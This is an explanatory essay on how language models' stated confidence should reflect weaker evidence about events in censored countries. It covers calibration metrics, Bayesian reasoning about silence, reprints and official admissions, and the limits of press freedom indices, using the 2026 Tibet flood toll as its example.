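# Calibrating AI models' confidence about events in countries with censored media

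## What the question is and the terms it needs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about world events with varying certainty. That certainty helps a reader only if it matches the strength of the evidence. Many independent reporters cover some countries, while in others the government controls most of what the press publishes. Calibrating a model's confidence about censored countries means making its certainty reflect that difference.

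On 26 August 2026, flash floods and mudslides struck the border between Nepal and Tibet, a region that China governs. Asking how many people the disaster killed in Nepal seems much like asking how many it killed in Tibet. Twelve days after the floods, Nepal had reported over 1,300 dead and nearly 5,000 missing, and China over 40 dead and more than 500 missing, according to NPR's *As Nepal identifies those killed in the floods, questions grow* (2026).

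Reporters could test the Nepali figure. NPR spoke to aid agencies on the ground and to a rescue pilot, and foreign journalists interviewed survivors without restrictions, as UTS's *Barring access and promoting positive news* (2026) describes. China let in only a few foreign outlets, after more than a week of requests, for a carefully arranged visit. No outsider has been able to verify the Tibetan toll. *China confirms 43 dead in mudslide, Tibetan resident says 26 dead* (2026), from the US-funded broadcaster RFA, quoted a resident who said 26 people had died in one village, Risur, when the official total was 43. Both numbers can be true only if Risur accounts for about three-fifths of the official dead. China's foreign ministry denies understating the losses.

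Suppose a model gives death tolls of "about 1,300" for Nepal and "43" for Tibet, each with 90% confidence. That is too high for either as a final toll, since thousands were still missing in Nepal. But the uncertainty about Nepal is publicly known and shrinks as searchers find people. The uncertainty about Tibet may never shrink, and a reader who sees 90% for both can't see that difference. The reader also can't tell whether the model is 90% confident that 43 people died or only that China reported 43 deaths, which is a much safer claim.

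The trouble with the Tibetan number lies partly in its evidence environment, the conditions under which people record, check and publish facts about a place. A government issued the number, but governments issue most death tolls. Jiji Press' *Noto Quake Victims Mourned on 2nd Anniversary* (2026) gives a count of 698 dead in Japan's 2024 Noto earthquake, which comes from the prefectural government and includes people who died of indirect causes. Japan's evidence environment is different. A press freedom index, a yearly country score for how freely journalists can work, is a rough measure of that difference.

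### How a model learns from text

A developer trains a language model on a very large body of text, most of it copied from the web. FineWeb, an open collection of English web pages, holds more than 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up a model's input and output. During training, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a passage, then adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. After enough passages, it will continue "The capital of Nepal is" with "Kathmandu". The parameters blend everything in the text, without a dependable record of who made a statement or how that person found out.

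A model reproduces frequent statements more easily because each copy in its training data pushes its parameters in the same direction. A death toll that appears in ten thousand articles becomes a likely continuation, while one from a single blog post may have almost no effect. Training itself does not distinguish ten thousand independently reported articles from ten thousand reprints of one press release. Developers remove duplicate pages, but incompletely. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. The makers of those collections had removed duplicates within each periodic crawl of the web but not across crawls. Removing duplicates across crawls too would leave 58 million articles.

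A model whose training ended before August 2026 has nothing in its parameters about the flood. Retrieval fills such gaps without changing the parameters. When a user asks a question, a search component fetches documents and the model uses them to answer. Retrieval can supply recent facts and a link to their source, but it draws on the same web. If one government wrote nearly everything available about an event, most of the fetched pages will give that government's account.

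### Confidence and how to score it

Stated confidence is the probability or verbal certainty that a model attaches to its own answer, such as "80% sure" or "almost certainly". The model generates it as text, like the rest of its reply. Users see only this text, but researchers can sometimes also see the probabilities the model computed for each token. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that either measure can be accurate while the other is not.

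Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, because even a calibrated model gets one in five of these answers wrong. The confidence gap is the mean stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right, so a positive gap means overconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a positive gap of nine percentage points across eleven models.

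Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

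An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. Two models answer the same five questions, three about an open country and two about a closed one. Both get the same four right.

| Question | Outcome | Model A: confidence | Model A: squared difference | Model B: confidence | Model B: squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, 1 | right (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
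| Open country, 2 | right (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Open country, 3 | right (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Closed country, 1 | right (1) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Closed country, 2 | wrong (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The Brier score is the mean of the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Model A's squared differences add up to 0.55 over five answers, so its score is 0.11. Model B's add up to 0.80, so its score is 0.16. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence scores 0.25. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a question set of their own, and the best model scored 0.103.

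If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model gives it confidence p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when p equals q, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. The second term is largest when q is one half, so even a perfectly calibrated model will score worse on questions it has about an even chance of getting right than on questions it nearly always gets right. A worse score for closed countries therefore does not prove worse calibration there.

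Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the differences with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Model A fills two bins. At 0.9 it has three answers, all right, so the difference is 0.1 with a weight of three-fifths. At 0.6 it has two answers, one right, so the difference is again 0.1, with a weight of two-fifths. Its ECE is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. Model B puts everything into one bin at 0.8, where four of five answers are right, and its ECE is zero. (Five answers suffice for the arithmetic only. In real tests the result also shifts with the choice of bins, one of the weaknesses that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list.)

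Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence scores don't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy brings the error to zero while giving right and wrong answers identical scores. Model B's AUROC is therefore 0.5. Model A's is 0.875, because it ranks three of the four right answers above the wrong one and ties on the fourth. Splitting model B's answers by country also reveals the problem. Its confidence gap is −0.2 for the open country and +0.3 for the closed one, and the two cancel in the total because the open country supplied more questions. A test that pools all countries can therefore miss overconfidence about the closed ones.

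### Two demands on an answer

Even model A meets only one of the demands that a reader might reasonably make. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the question of when to believe an output from the question of what evidence supports it. For the second question, they have in mind methods that trace an output back to particular training texts. For a reader of news, the second demand is simply that the answer indicate how good the evidence is.

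A model might answer "43, and I am 50% sure" when someone asks how many people died in Tibet, and over hundreds of questions its answers at 50% might turn out right half the time. Such a model fully meets the first demand, but the reader does not learn why the number is 50%. Good sources may disagree. The event may barely appear in the training text, in which case a quick search would settle the question. Or one government may have published the only figure and kept everyone else out, so that more searching turns up only more copies of that figure. Researchers usually call uncertainty reducible when it comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and they recommend retrieval or further training to reduce it. Both depend on somebody having published the missing knowledge.

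A model can also fail in the opposite way, by describing the evidence well but stating a confidence that doesn't reflect it. For example, it might say that the toll of 43 comes only from the Chinese government, that outsiders could not check it and that a resident reported 26 deaths in one village, yet still give 95% confidence that 43 is the true number.

High confidence based on a single source can be justified. If a state news agency reports the date of a party congress, the date is almost certainly right, so a model can reasonably assign it a 97% probability while stating that the agency is the only source.

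### How a state shapes the record

Censors can remove reports after publication. In *How China buried Tibet flood images after Nepal disaster*, written for the German broadcaster DW, Zheng (2026) reported that censors erased viral footage of the August flood. Human Rights Watch's *Tibet Flood Victims Have a Right to Be Heard* (2026) describes the footage, which shows people fleeing as water overwhelms the border post at Gyirong. The footage had already circulated abroad, so the removal was incomplete. China's foreign ministry denies that any removal took place. How often a report appears in a model's training text depends on how many copies are still online when a crawler, the program that collects web pages, reaches them.

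A state can also make a report hard to reach without removing it, which the political scientist Margaret Roberts calls friction. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises Roberts's finding that added difficulty deters many users even when determined ones can get around the obstacle. People who gather facts face similar obstacles. The resident who spoke to RFA walked for about three hours around a mountain to look for relatives, because the authorities had restricted entry to the disaster zone. Human Rights Watch received reports that officials barred Chinese journalists from the area and from interviewing families. Police punished at least 10 people for "rumormongering". *ICT calls for timely, independent information and access to Tibet*, from the International Campaign for Tibet, a group that campaigns on the issue, puts the number at 19 or more. Punishment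 discourages other witnesses, and researchers who count deleted pages can't detect reports that people were too afraid to write.

Flooding works through the volume of material published. On Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, a memorial hashtag and eight other topics about the disaster topped the trending list, and three of the eight praised the police. The Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper known for investigations, ran only one front-page story on the flood in the first days, a reprint from Xinhua. Xinhua is part of the state-controlled media, the outlets whose editorial line a government sets. The term excludes independent public broadcasters that a state funds. The reprint added a second publisher but not an independent origin, meaning a source that learned of the event by its own means. Repetition makes a statement easier for a model to reproduce, so flooding may affect models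 more than removal does, though coverage of this one disaster is not enough to establish that.

Cutting communications stops reports at their source. After the earthquake of 28 March 2025, Myanmar's military limited internet access in severely affected areas, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Within days the military had reported more than 1,700 deaths, while US Geological Survey estimates suggested that 10,000 or more were possible. Early counts normally lag, which explains part of the difference, but the internet restrictions left outsiders with little means of telling how much.

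Not every fact from a censored country is doubtful. Liu and colleagues review research finding that Chinese censors often leave harsh criticism of the government online and concentrate on posts that could help people act together. Controls also change. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which monitors censorship, told NPR that Chinese outlets defied an explicit ban and sent hundreds of journalists to the scene of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. A level of confidence that suits one topic or year in a country may therefore be wrong for another.

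Research on state media in language models has been largely separate from research on calibration. Li and colleagues measure how much state media text the training datasets contain. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how such text changes models' answers in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) measures which outlets AI systems cite. Calibration studies such as Michael and colleagues' score confidence on trivia, school science and exam problems, and do not sort their questions by the evidence environment of the country concerned.

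## How much confidence reports, copies and silence can justify

Calling a model too sure about an event requires a standard: the confidence that the available evidence justifies. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how new evidence should change a belief, supplies one. It is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then:

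odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them back into a probability. A ratio above 1 raises the probability and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

### Reports, denials and admissions

Suppose an army enters a remote district, and an analyst who knows the record of similar operations puts the probability of a massacre at 20%. This starting value is the prior. In each row, the analyst starts from 20% and learns one more thing. All the numbers are invented.

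| Evidence | Chance of it if the massacre happened | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No independent report, open country | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1% |
| No independent report, closed country | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 18% |
| Official denial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 19% |
| Official admission | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 93% |

The same silence has very different effects in the two countries. If only 5% of massacres go unreported, silence nearly rules one out. If 90% go unreported, silence leaves the analyst almost where they started. (Both rows assume that nobody reports a massacre that did not happen. Allowing for a few false reports hardly changes the results.)

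The denial barely changes the estimate, because this government would almost certainly deny a massacre whether or not its soldiers had committed one. But governments rarely admit to killings that never took place, so an admission is fifty times more likely if the massacre happened than if it didn't. A model that discounted everything a censoring government published would therefore also be badly calibrated.

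An admission is strong evidence only for what it concedes. China's report of 43 flood deaths in Tibet is good evidence that at least about 43 people died, since the government had little to gain by inventing deaths, but it is much weaker evidence that no more than 43 died. Admitting something small can even help hide something large. *State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015), an economic analysis of when rulers suppress news, cites a result by Dziuda in which a biased expert volunteers some unfavourable information to look unbiased.

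The analyst can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their ratios. In the closed country, silence followed by an admission gives odds of 0.25 × 0.90 × 50 = 11.25, or a probability of 92%. But multiplying is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other given whether the massacre happened, and news reports often are not.

### Fifty copies of one dispatch

Suppose that a news agency in the closed country would report the massacre with probability 0.10 if it happened and 0.01 if it did not. Its dispatch has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of the massacre from 20% to 71%. If fifty newspapers reprint whatever the agency sends, they are as likely to reprint a false dispatch as a true one, so the reprints have a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 71%. An analyst who mistook the reprints for fifty independent reports would multiply the odds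 by ten for each one and end up practically certain.

A second agency that found its own witness would raise the probability to 96%. One more independent source therefore raises the probability more than any number of reprints would. This matters especially for language models, because they tend to favour claims that appear often.

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) shows how copying can make a majority vote less accurate. In its example, three websites list the employers of five researchers, and only one site is right about all five. A vote among the three sites gets four researchers right and ties on the fifth. Two more sites then copy the least accurate of the three, one exactly and the other with a single change. A vote among all five sites gets three researchers wrong.

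Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than agreement alone, since accurate sources agree simply because they are accurate. If ten articles about a massacre all contain the same misspelling of the village's name, they probably have one origin. Berti-Equille and colleagues also warn that a source may copy some of its material and gather the rest itself. A newspaper that reprints a state agency's reports on national politics may still send its own reporter to a local fire, so an analyst has to judge its independence separately for each claim.

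### Sources that are partly dependent

Many sources fall between a pure copy and a fully independent report. The weight a second report deserves depends on how much more likely it is if the event happened than if it didn't, given that the first report already exists. If an editor phones the district before reprinting and prints 80% of true dispatches and 40% of false ones, a reprint has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of the event from 71% to 83%. A fully independent report with a ratio of 10 would have raised it to 96%.

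*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an example in which two friends predict a storm by imperfectly passing on weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time. The first friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second friend's raises it to 82% if the two heard different forecasts, but only to 76% if they heard the same one. The second prediction still helps when the forecast is shared, because the match makes it more likely that the first friend heard the forecast correctly. But however many friends repeat that forecast, the probability can't rise above 80%, because the forecast itself is no more reliable than that. Similarly, fifty reprints of a dispatch can establish beyond doubt what it said without settling whether it was true.

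Sources can depend on each other without copying. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish sources that share evidence, confer with each other, or have a common background that affects their reliability. Foreign correspondents on the same official tour work for different companies and write their own articles, but they all see what their hosts show them. On questions about places off the tour's route, their articles are close to a single source.

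Numerical estimates such as death tolls can be discounted more directly. If n equally precise estimates have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, their average is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of fifty estimates is as precise as that of just under two independent ones, and adding more estimates would never raise that number above two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and described them as remarkably low.

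These calculations require knowing who heard what from whom. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, who listens to the other two and passes on only a conclusion. The right discount depends on how well the third friend allowed for the overlap, which their method cannot determine. Readers of an article that cites unnamed "reports" also don't know how well its writer allowed for overlap. They can calculate twice, first counting only the sources that clearly had their own access and then counting every source that might have had it. If the dispatches in the example came from one agency and perhaps a second, the answer is between 71% and 96%.

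### What silence says about coverage

People often treat silence about an event as evidence that it didn't happen. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011) examined this habit in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. In an essay for the Illinois Times, he writes that sports fans worried about their team trading its star player can reasonably take the absence of news to mean that no trade has happened yet. But a friend of his used the same reasoning to deny, wrongly, that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply in two decades. The decline had attracted little coverage, even though no censor had hidden it.

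"I would have heard" is a weaker argument for a language model, because a report must also reach the model. Suppose that reporters in the open country cover 95% of massacres, but only half of those reports get into a model's training text in a form it can reproduce. The model would then lack any account of a real massacre 52.5% of the time (the 5% that nobody reported, plus half of the other 95%). The lack of an account would lower the probability of a massacre from 20% to only about 12%, compared with 1% for an analyst who can read the whole press. A model that assumes no report exists because it can't recall one will be too sure that nothing happened.

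Governments can also buy or pressure the press, which economists call media capture, to make an event less likely to be reported. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) analyses a government that pays outlets to withhold proof of its misconduct. One outlet with the story is enough to inform every voter, so the government has to buy all of them or none. An outlet that refused while the others accepted would have the story to itself, so the government must pay every outlet the full value of an exclusive.

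Suppose staying in office is worth 100 to the government and an exclusive is worth 10 to an outlet. The government has to spend 2 for every 1 that an outlet receives, because laws and the risk of prosecution make payments awkward. Silencing an outlet then costs 20. Silencing four costs 80, so the government silences them all. Silencing six would cost 120, more than staying in office is worth, so it silences none. If the state owned the outlets and could reward them by spending 1 for every 1 they received, silencing six would cost 60, and all six would keep quiet.

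In Besley and Prat's analysis, suppression is either complete or absent. When it is complete, every scandal goes unreported, so silence has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. They find that countries with no reported scandals have either a very independent press, which deters misconduct, or a very pliable one, which hides it. The number of outlets can also mislead. In a version where outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, the government buys only those that spend the most. Only those few find a story that is hard to uncover, and the government can afford to silence them. If the story is easy enough for weaker outlets to find, too many have it for the government to buy them all, so it buys none. The analysis covers payments in democracies, not prison or outright bans, which make outlets even easier to silence.

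### When silence reveals bad news

In the cases so far, silence has either lowered the probability of a massacre or left it unchanged. Silence can also raise the probability of bad news, when someone with good news would have spoken up. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved this for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may withhold any of them but may not lie. A buyer who can detect withholding assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

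*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) sets out this reasoning for companies, and the same reasoning applies to four provincial governors after an earthquake. Their provinces have 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 dead. Each governor knows the local toll, wants the public to believe it is low, and can prove the true toll by letting in inspectors. The public knows the four tolls but not which province has which.

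1. The governor with no deaths invites the inspectors.
2. The public now knows that the three silent provinces have 10, 100 and 1,000 dead, an average of 370. The governor with 10 deaths looks better by proving it.
3. The two remaining provinces average 550, so the governor with 100 deaths discloses as well.
4. Only the province with 1,000 dead stays silent, and everyone can work out why.

The chain works only if the public knows that every governor has a count. Milgrom acknowledged that the proof in effect lets the buyer verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", and left open the case where the buyer can't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up that case for company managers, who may have learned nothing and can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe disclosure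 in Dye's model as only partial, because investors can't tell whether a silent manager is ignorant or hiding something bad.

Now suppose the earthquake has cut roads, so each governor has only a 50% chance of having a count, and the four tolls are equally likely in any province. Governors who know of 100 deaths or fewer still disclose them. Those who know of 1,000 deaths stay silent, as do those without a count. Before anyone speaks, a province has a 25% chance of 1,000 deaths, the worst toll. Silence raises that chance to 40%, compared with 100% if every governor had a count and 27% if only one in ten did.

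In a censored country, an outsider who finds no figures for a remote district often can't tell whether officials suppressed them or never collected them. Governments can also lie, which Milgrom's salesman cannot, so an official statement that nobody died doesn't count as disclosure unless outsiders can check it. Refusing them access is some evidence of bad news, but it is weaker evidence if the government often bars visitors anyway. Suppose the probability of a massacre is initially 20%, and the government would bar visitors 95% of the time after one. If it would bar them 20% of the time otherwise, a refusal raises the probability of a massacre to 54%. If it would bar them 80% of the time otherwise, a refusal raises it only to 23%.

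Jung and Kwon describe one way to tell whether someone silent is withholding information or doesn't have it. If investors learn bad news from another source and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, the managers must have had that information all along. Similarly, a government that publishes a detailed count only after a leak shows that it had chosen to stay silent.

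Shadmehr and Bernhardt apply this reasoning to censorship. In their model, a ruler suppresses any news worse than some threshold. Citizens who see no news grow more suspicious, but they can't be sure anything was suppressed, because perhaps nothing happened or journalists uncovered nothing. Where the press usually finds things out, silence makes citizens more suspicious, so the ruler suppresses only very bad news. Where the press is weak, the ruler suppresses even modestly bad news, so silence can mean calm, minor trouble or disaster.

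### If the input probabilities are guesses

Nobody can look up the chance that a massacre in a given district would go unreported. Past cases help to estimate it, but the known ones all eventually came to light, so they understate the unreported share. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) similarly argues that an absence of evidence is typically not objective evidence that something is absent, because it lacks the objective likelihoods that such evidence requires. The paper responds to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who had argued that an absence of evidence is typically weak evidence of absence.

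The practical remedy is to repeat the calculation with every set of inputs an informed person might defend. The columns for silence below differ in the assumed share of massacres that would go unreported.

| Prior | Silence, 5% unreported | Silence, 50% unreported | Silence, 90% unreported | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 3% | 5% | 72% |
| 20% | 1% | 11% | 18% | 93% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 47% | 98% |

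In a country where most massacres get reported, people who start from very different priors all put the chance that one happened at 5% or less when they see no reports. Where few get reported, their estimates still range from 5% to 47%, because much of each estimate comes from the prior. A model that gives 18% there has not necessarily done better than one that gives 10%. Being 99% sure that no massacre happened is harder to defend, because with 90% of massacres unreported, a model would need a prior of about 1% to be that confident.

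The admission is more robust, though its ratio is also a guess. If false admissions were ten times as common, at 0.01, the ratio would fall to 5 and the middle row would give 56% instead of 93%. Someone who relies on an admission should therefore ask why this government might make a false one. Blaming an enemy for a massacre, for example, doesn't count as an admission, because the government benefits from the claim.

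### If the other sources have motives too

Exiles, rights groups and foreign governments often supply the only alternative to the official account, and many of them want the censoring government to look bad. The same ratio applies to their reports, and a motive matters only as far as it changes how often a source would publish the claim if it were false.

Reports from two groups that dislike the government equally can deserve very different weight. An exile group that passes on every rumour might report a massacre with probability 0.9 if one happened and 0.6 if not. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability of a massacre from 20% to 27%. A rights group that publishes only after interviewing two witnesses separately might report one with probability 0.10 if it happened and 0.002 if not. This group would fail to report nine massacres in ten, but its reports have a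 ratio of 50, the same as the official admission.

Statements against a source's interest deserve extra weight. If an exile group investigates a rumoured massacre and concludes that it did not happen, that is better evidence than a government denial, because the group would have preferred the opposite finding. Likewise, confirmation of a massacre by an ally of the accused government is usually stronger evidence than an accusation by a rival.

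Critics of a government copy reports as often as the state press does. Several exile organisations may depend on the same contact inside the country, and a foreign ministry may cite a rights group that relied on the ministry's own earlier statement. An analyst should trace these accounts to their origins before counting them as separate evidence.

Opposed sources can still agree on part of a claim. The official toll of the Tibetan flood was 43, and the resident who spoke to RFA said that 26 people had died in a single village. The total is in doubt, but both accounts support a toll of at least 26. A model could justifiably be very confident of that minimum and much less confident that 43 is the full toll.

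## Measuring how good the evidence from a country is

How confident anyone can be about an event depends on whether people could find out what happened and publish it. Nobody measures that directly for every country, so researchers mostly use yearly press freedom ratings, which cover nearly the whole world. These ratings help to sort countries, but they can be very misleading about the evidence for a particular event.

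### How the World Press Freedom Index works

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), an organisation that defends journalists, has published the World Press Freedom Index since 2002. The 2026 edition covers 180 countries and territories. RSF defines press freedom as journalists' ability to choose, produce and spread news in the public interest without interference or threats to their safety (DW, *World press freedom hits new low as authoritarianism rises*, 2026). The index therefore rates journalists' working conditions rather than the accuracy of what they publish.

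Most of each score comes from a questionnaire that RSF sends to journalists, researchers, academics and human rights defenders. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 version had 117 questions. The questions cover politics, law, economics, society and culture, and safety. Each of these five areas gets a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the freest, and the country's total is the mean of the five.

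RSF also counts abuses against journalists and outlets, which affect only the safety score. According to RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026 Methodik* (2026), abuses make up a third of that score and the safety questions the other two-thirds, so abuses account for one-fifteenth of the total. For example, if a country scores 30 in each of the other four groups and 60 on the safety questions, its total ranges from 32 with the worst abuse score (0) to 38.7 with the best (100).

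RSF sorts the totals into five bands: good (above 85), satisfactory (70 to 85), problematic (55 to 70), difficult (40 to 55) and very serious (below 40). RSF's *Clasificación 2026* (2026) places 52.2% of countries in the lowest two bands.

| Country | 2025 score | 2026 score | 2026 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 92.31 | 92.72 | Good |
| Japan | 63.14 | 62.90 | Problematic |
| Nepal | 55.20 | 54.80 | Difficult |
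| Niger | 57.05 | 46.02 | Difficult |
| Syria | 15.82 | 39.44 | Very serious |
| China | 14.80 | 13.85 | Very serious |

A country's score is more useful than its band or rank. Nepal dropped a band by losing less than half a point, while Syria gained almost 24 points after the fall of the Assad government and stayed in the lowest band. A country's rank also depends on other countries' scores. DW notes that South Africa has climbed the ranking since 2013 partly because other countries' scores fell.

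Each edition mainly describes the previous year, so the 2026 edition, which came out before the floods in Nepal and Tibet, reflects conditions in 2025. RSF has a special procedure for drastic changes, which it applied to Russia, Ukraine and Mali (RSF, 2022).

RSF does not publish how many people answer for each country. It told the Al Jazeera Journalism Review (*RSF's World Press Freedom Index*, 2026) that it keeps respondents' identities secret for their safety. That is a good reason to withhold names but doesn't explain withholding the number. The number matters because one unusual answer has more effect in a small group. If RSF averages the answers, one that is 30 points harsher than the rest lowers the result by 10 points when three people answer and by 1.5 points when twenty do.

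An RSF representative told Canadian parliamentarians that correspondents who can't be in a country monitor it from abroad. RSF therefore probably knows least about conditions in some of the countries that score worst on its index. The testimony, available on openparliament.ca, predates the index's 2022 change of method.

### V-Dem and Freedom House

The V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg publishes uncertainty intervals, which RSF does not. V-Dem asks several experts on each country to separately rate matters such as government censorship, harassment of journalists, self-censorship and media bias. A statistical model adjusts for experts who are stricter or less consistent than others and produces a best estimate with an interval around it. The interval widens when few experts answer or they disagree. If two countries' intervals overlap heavily, a tester shouldn't treat one as having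 the freer press.

V-Dem publishes separate ratings, so a tester can choose the ones that matter for a question. For example, censorship and harassment of journalists affect whether a massacre gets reported more directly than newspapers' finances do, but economics makes up a fifth of RSF's total score.

Freedom House, a US research and advocacy group, published press freedom ratings until 2017. It used 23 questions about law, politics and economics to rate countries from 0 (most free) to 100 (least free), the reverse of RSF's current scale. RSF's older editions also gave free countries low numbers, so a tester who combines old and new data without reversing one of the scales will get the result backwards. Freedom House's main survey, Freedom in the World, now has one question on independent media, worth up to 4 points, which is too coarse to separate most countries.

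RSF's and Freedom House's ratings grew more alike between 2002 and 2014, possibly because both became more accurate. But their staff and experts probably read many of the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between two independent sources would be.

### What a country score misses

None of these indices counts articles. Seychelles scores 73.04, more than twice India's 31.96. But India has thousands of newspapers, while Seychelles has little more than 100,000 people and probably a body of text small enough for a few publishers to dominate. A bus crash in India may well attract more independent reports than one in Seychelles.

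Reporting from outside a country can also improve or worsen without changing the country's press freedom score. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) describes how US cuts closed, suspended or shrank Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia (RFA) in countries where they were sometimes the last reliable source. RFA published the only outside account of deaths in the Tibetan village of Risur. Without that account, China's score would be the same, but readers would have one fewer source to check the official death toll against.

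Reporting conditions also vary within countries. RSF scores Hong Kong separately, at 39.49, but includes Tibet in China's score of 13.85, even though foreign journalists need special permission to travel to Tibet. Reporters in the same city might be free to write about football and food prices but not about the army. A yearly score also can't reflect a sudden communications shutdown, such as the internet restrictions after Myanmar's 2025 earthquake.

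A country's score can be a poor guide to the evidence about a particular event, as Gaza shows. RSF's score for Palestine rose from 27.41 in 2025 to 32.09 in 2026. But in January 2026 the Israeli government told the country's Supreme Court that it would keep barring foreign media from Gaza, and the court agreed, according to the Al Jazeera Journalism Review. The higher score therefore didn't mean that foreign reporters could more easily check an air strike there that month. Israel, which controlled their access, has an even higher score of 46.46.

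A low score would also mislead if it suggested that Gaza had no independent reporting. Palestinian journalists worked there throughout the war. RSF says the Israeli army has killed more than 220 of them since October 2023, at least 70 while they were working. Al Jazeera and the Palestinian Journalists Syndicate list 274 media workers killed, 260 of them journalists. RSF attributes the difference to its definition of a journalist. The Review has a stake in this dispute because it belongs to the Al Jazeera network, which Israel has targeted with a closure law. But its point about access doesn't depend on which count is right.

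### Press freedom, news coverage and recorded attacks

A press freedom score would still be a useful substitute for the volume of coverage if freer countries reliably got more coverage. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 188 natural disasters and 282 attacks from the first half of 2020, using about 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French. A program selected articles that were published within seven days of an event's start and contained words for its type and place. A language model then judged from each article's headline and first three sentences whether it was about such an event. The search found 27,441 articles.

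Cai and colleagues used regression to estimate how coverage changes with one factor while others stay fixed. Coverage correlated most strongly with the number of deaths and the affected country's economic characteristics. Eisensee and Strömberg had earlier found that a disaster in Africa might need 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage on US television. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that GDP explains Africa's lower coverage better than geography does. A poor country with a free press may therefore still get little coverage.

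Cai and colleagues do not single out press freedom as a predictor of coverage, but that doesn't show it has no effect. They took their list of attacks from the Global Terrorism Database, whose compilers rely on media reports, so the study could not include attacks that censors kept out of the news entirely. Leaving out those attacks would make any link between press freedom and coverage look weaker than it is.

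Researchers call this problem reporting bias, and it affects most conflict databases. Suppose a district has 100 attacks in a year, and a database records the 60 that reporters cover. The next year the army expels most reporters. Attacks rise to 150, but only 20% reach the news, so the database records 30. It shows violence falling by half in a year when violence actually rose by half. The political scientist Nils Weidmann found a related bias in Afghanistan when he compared news-based records with the US military's logs. News reports were more likely to include attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage.

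Earthquakes are easier to count because the US Geological Survey detects them with instruments, whether or not a reporter is nearby. Counting the deaths still requires people who can reach the area. Like a conflict database, RSF's tally of abuses can be low in a heavily censored country, because a government that has already driven out its independent journalists has few left to arrest.

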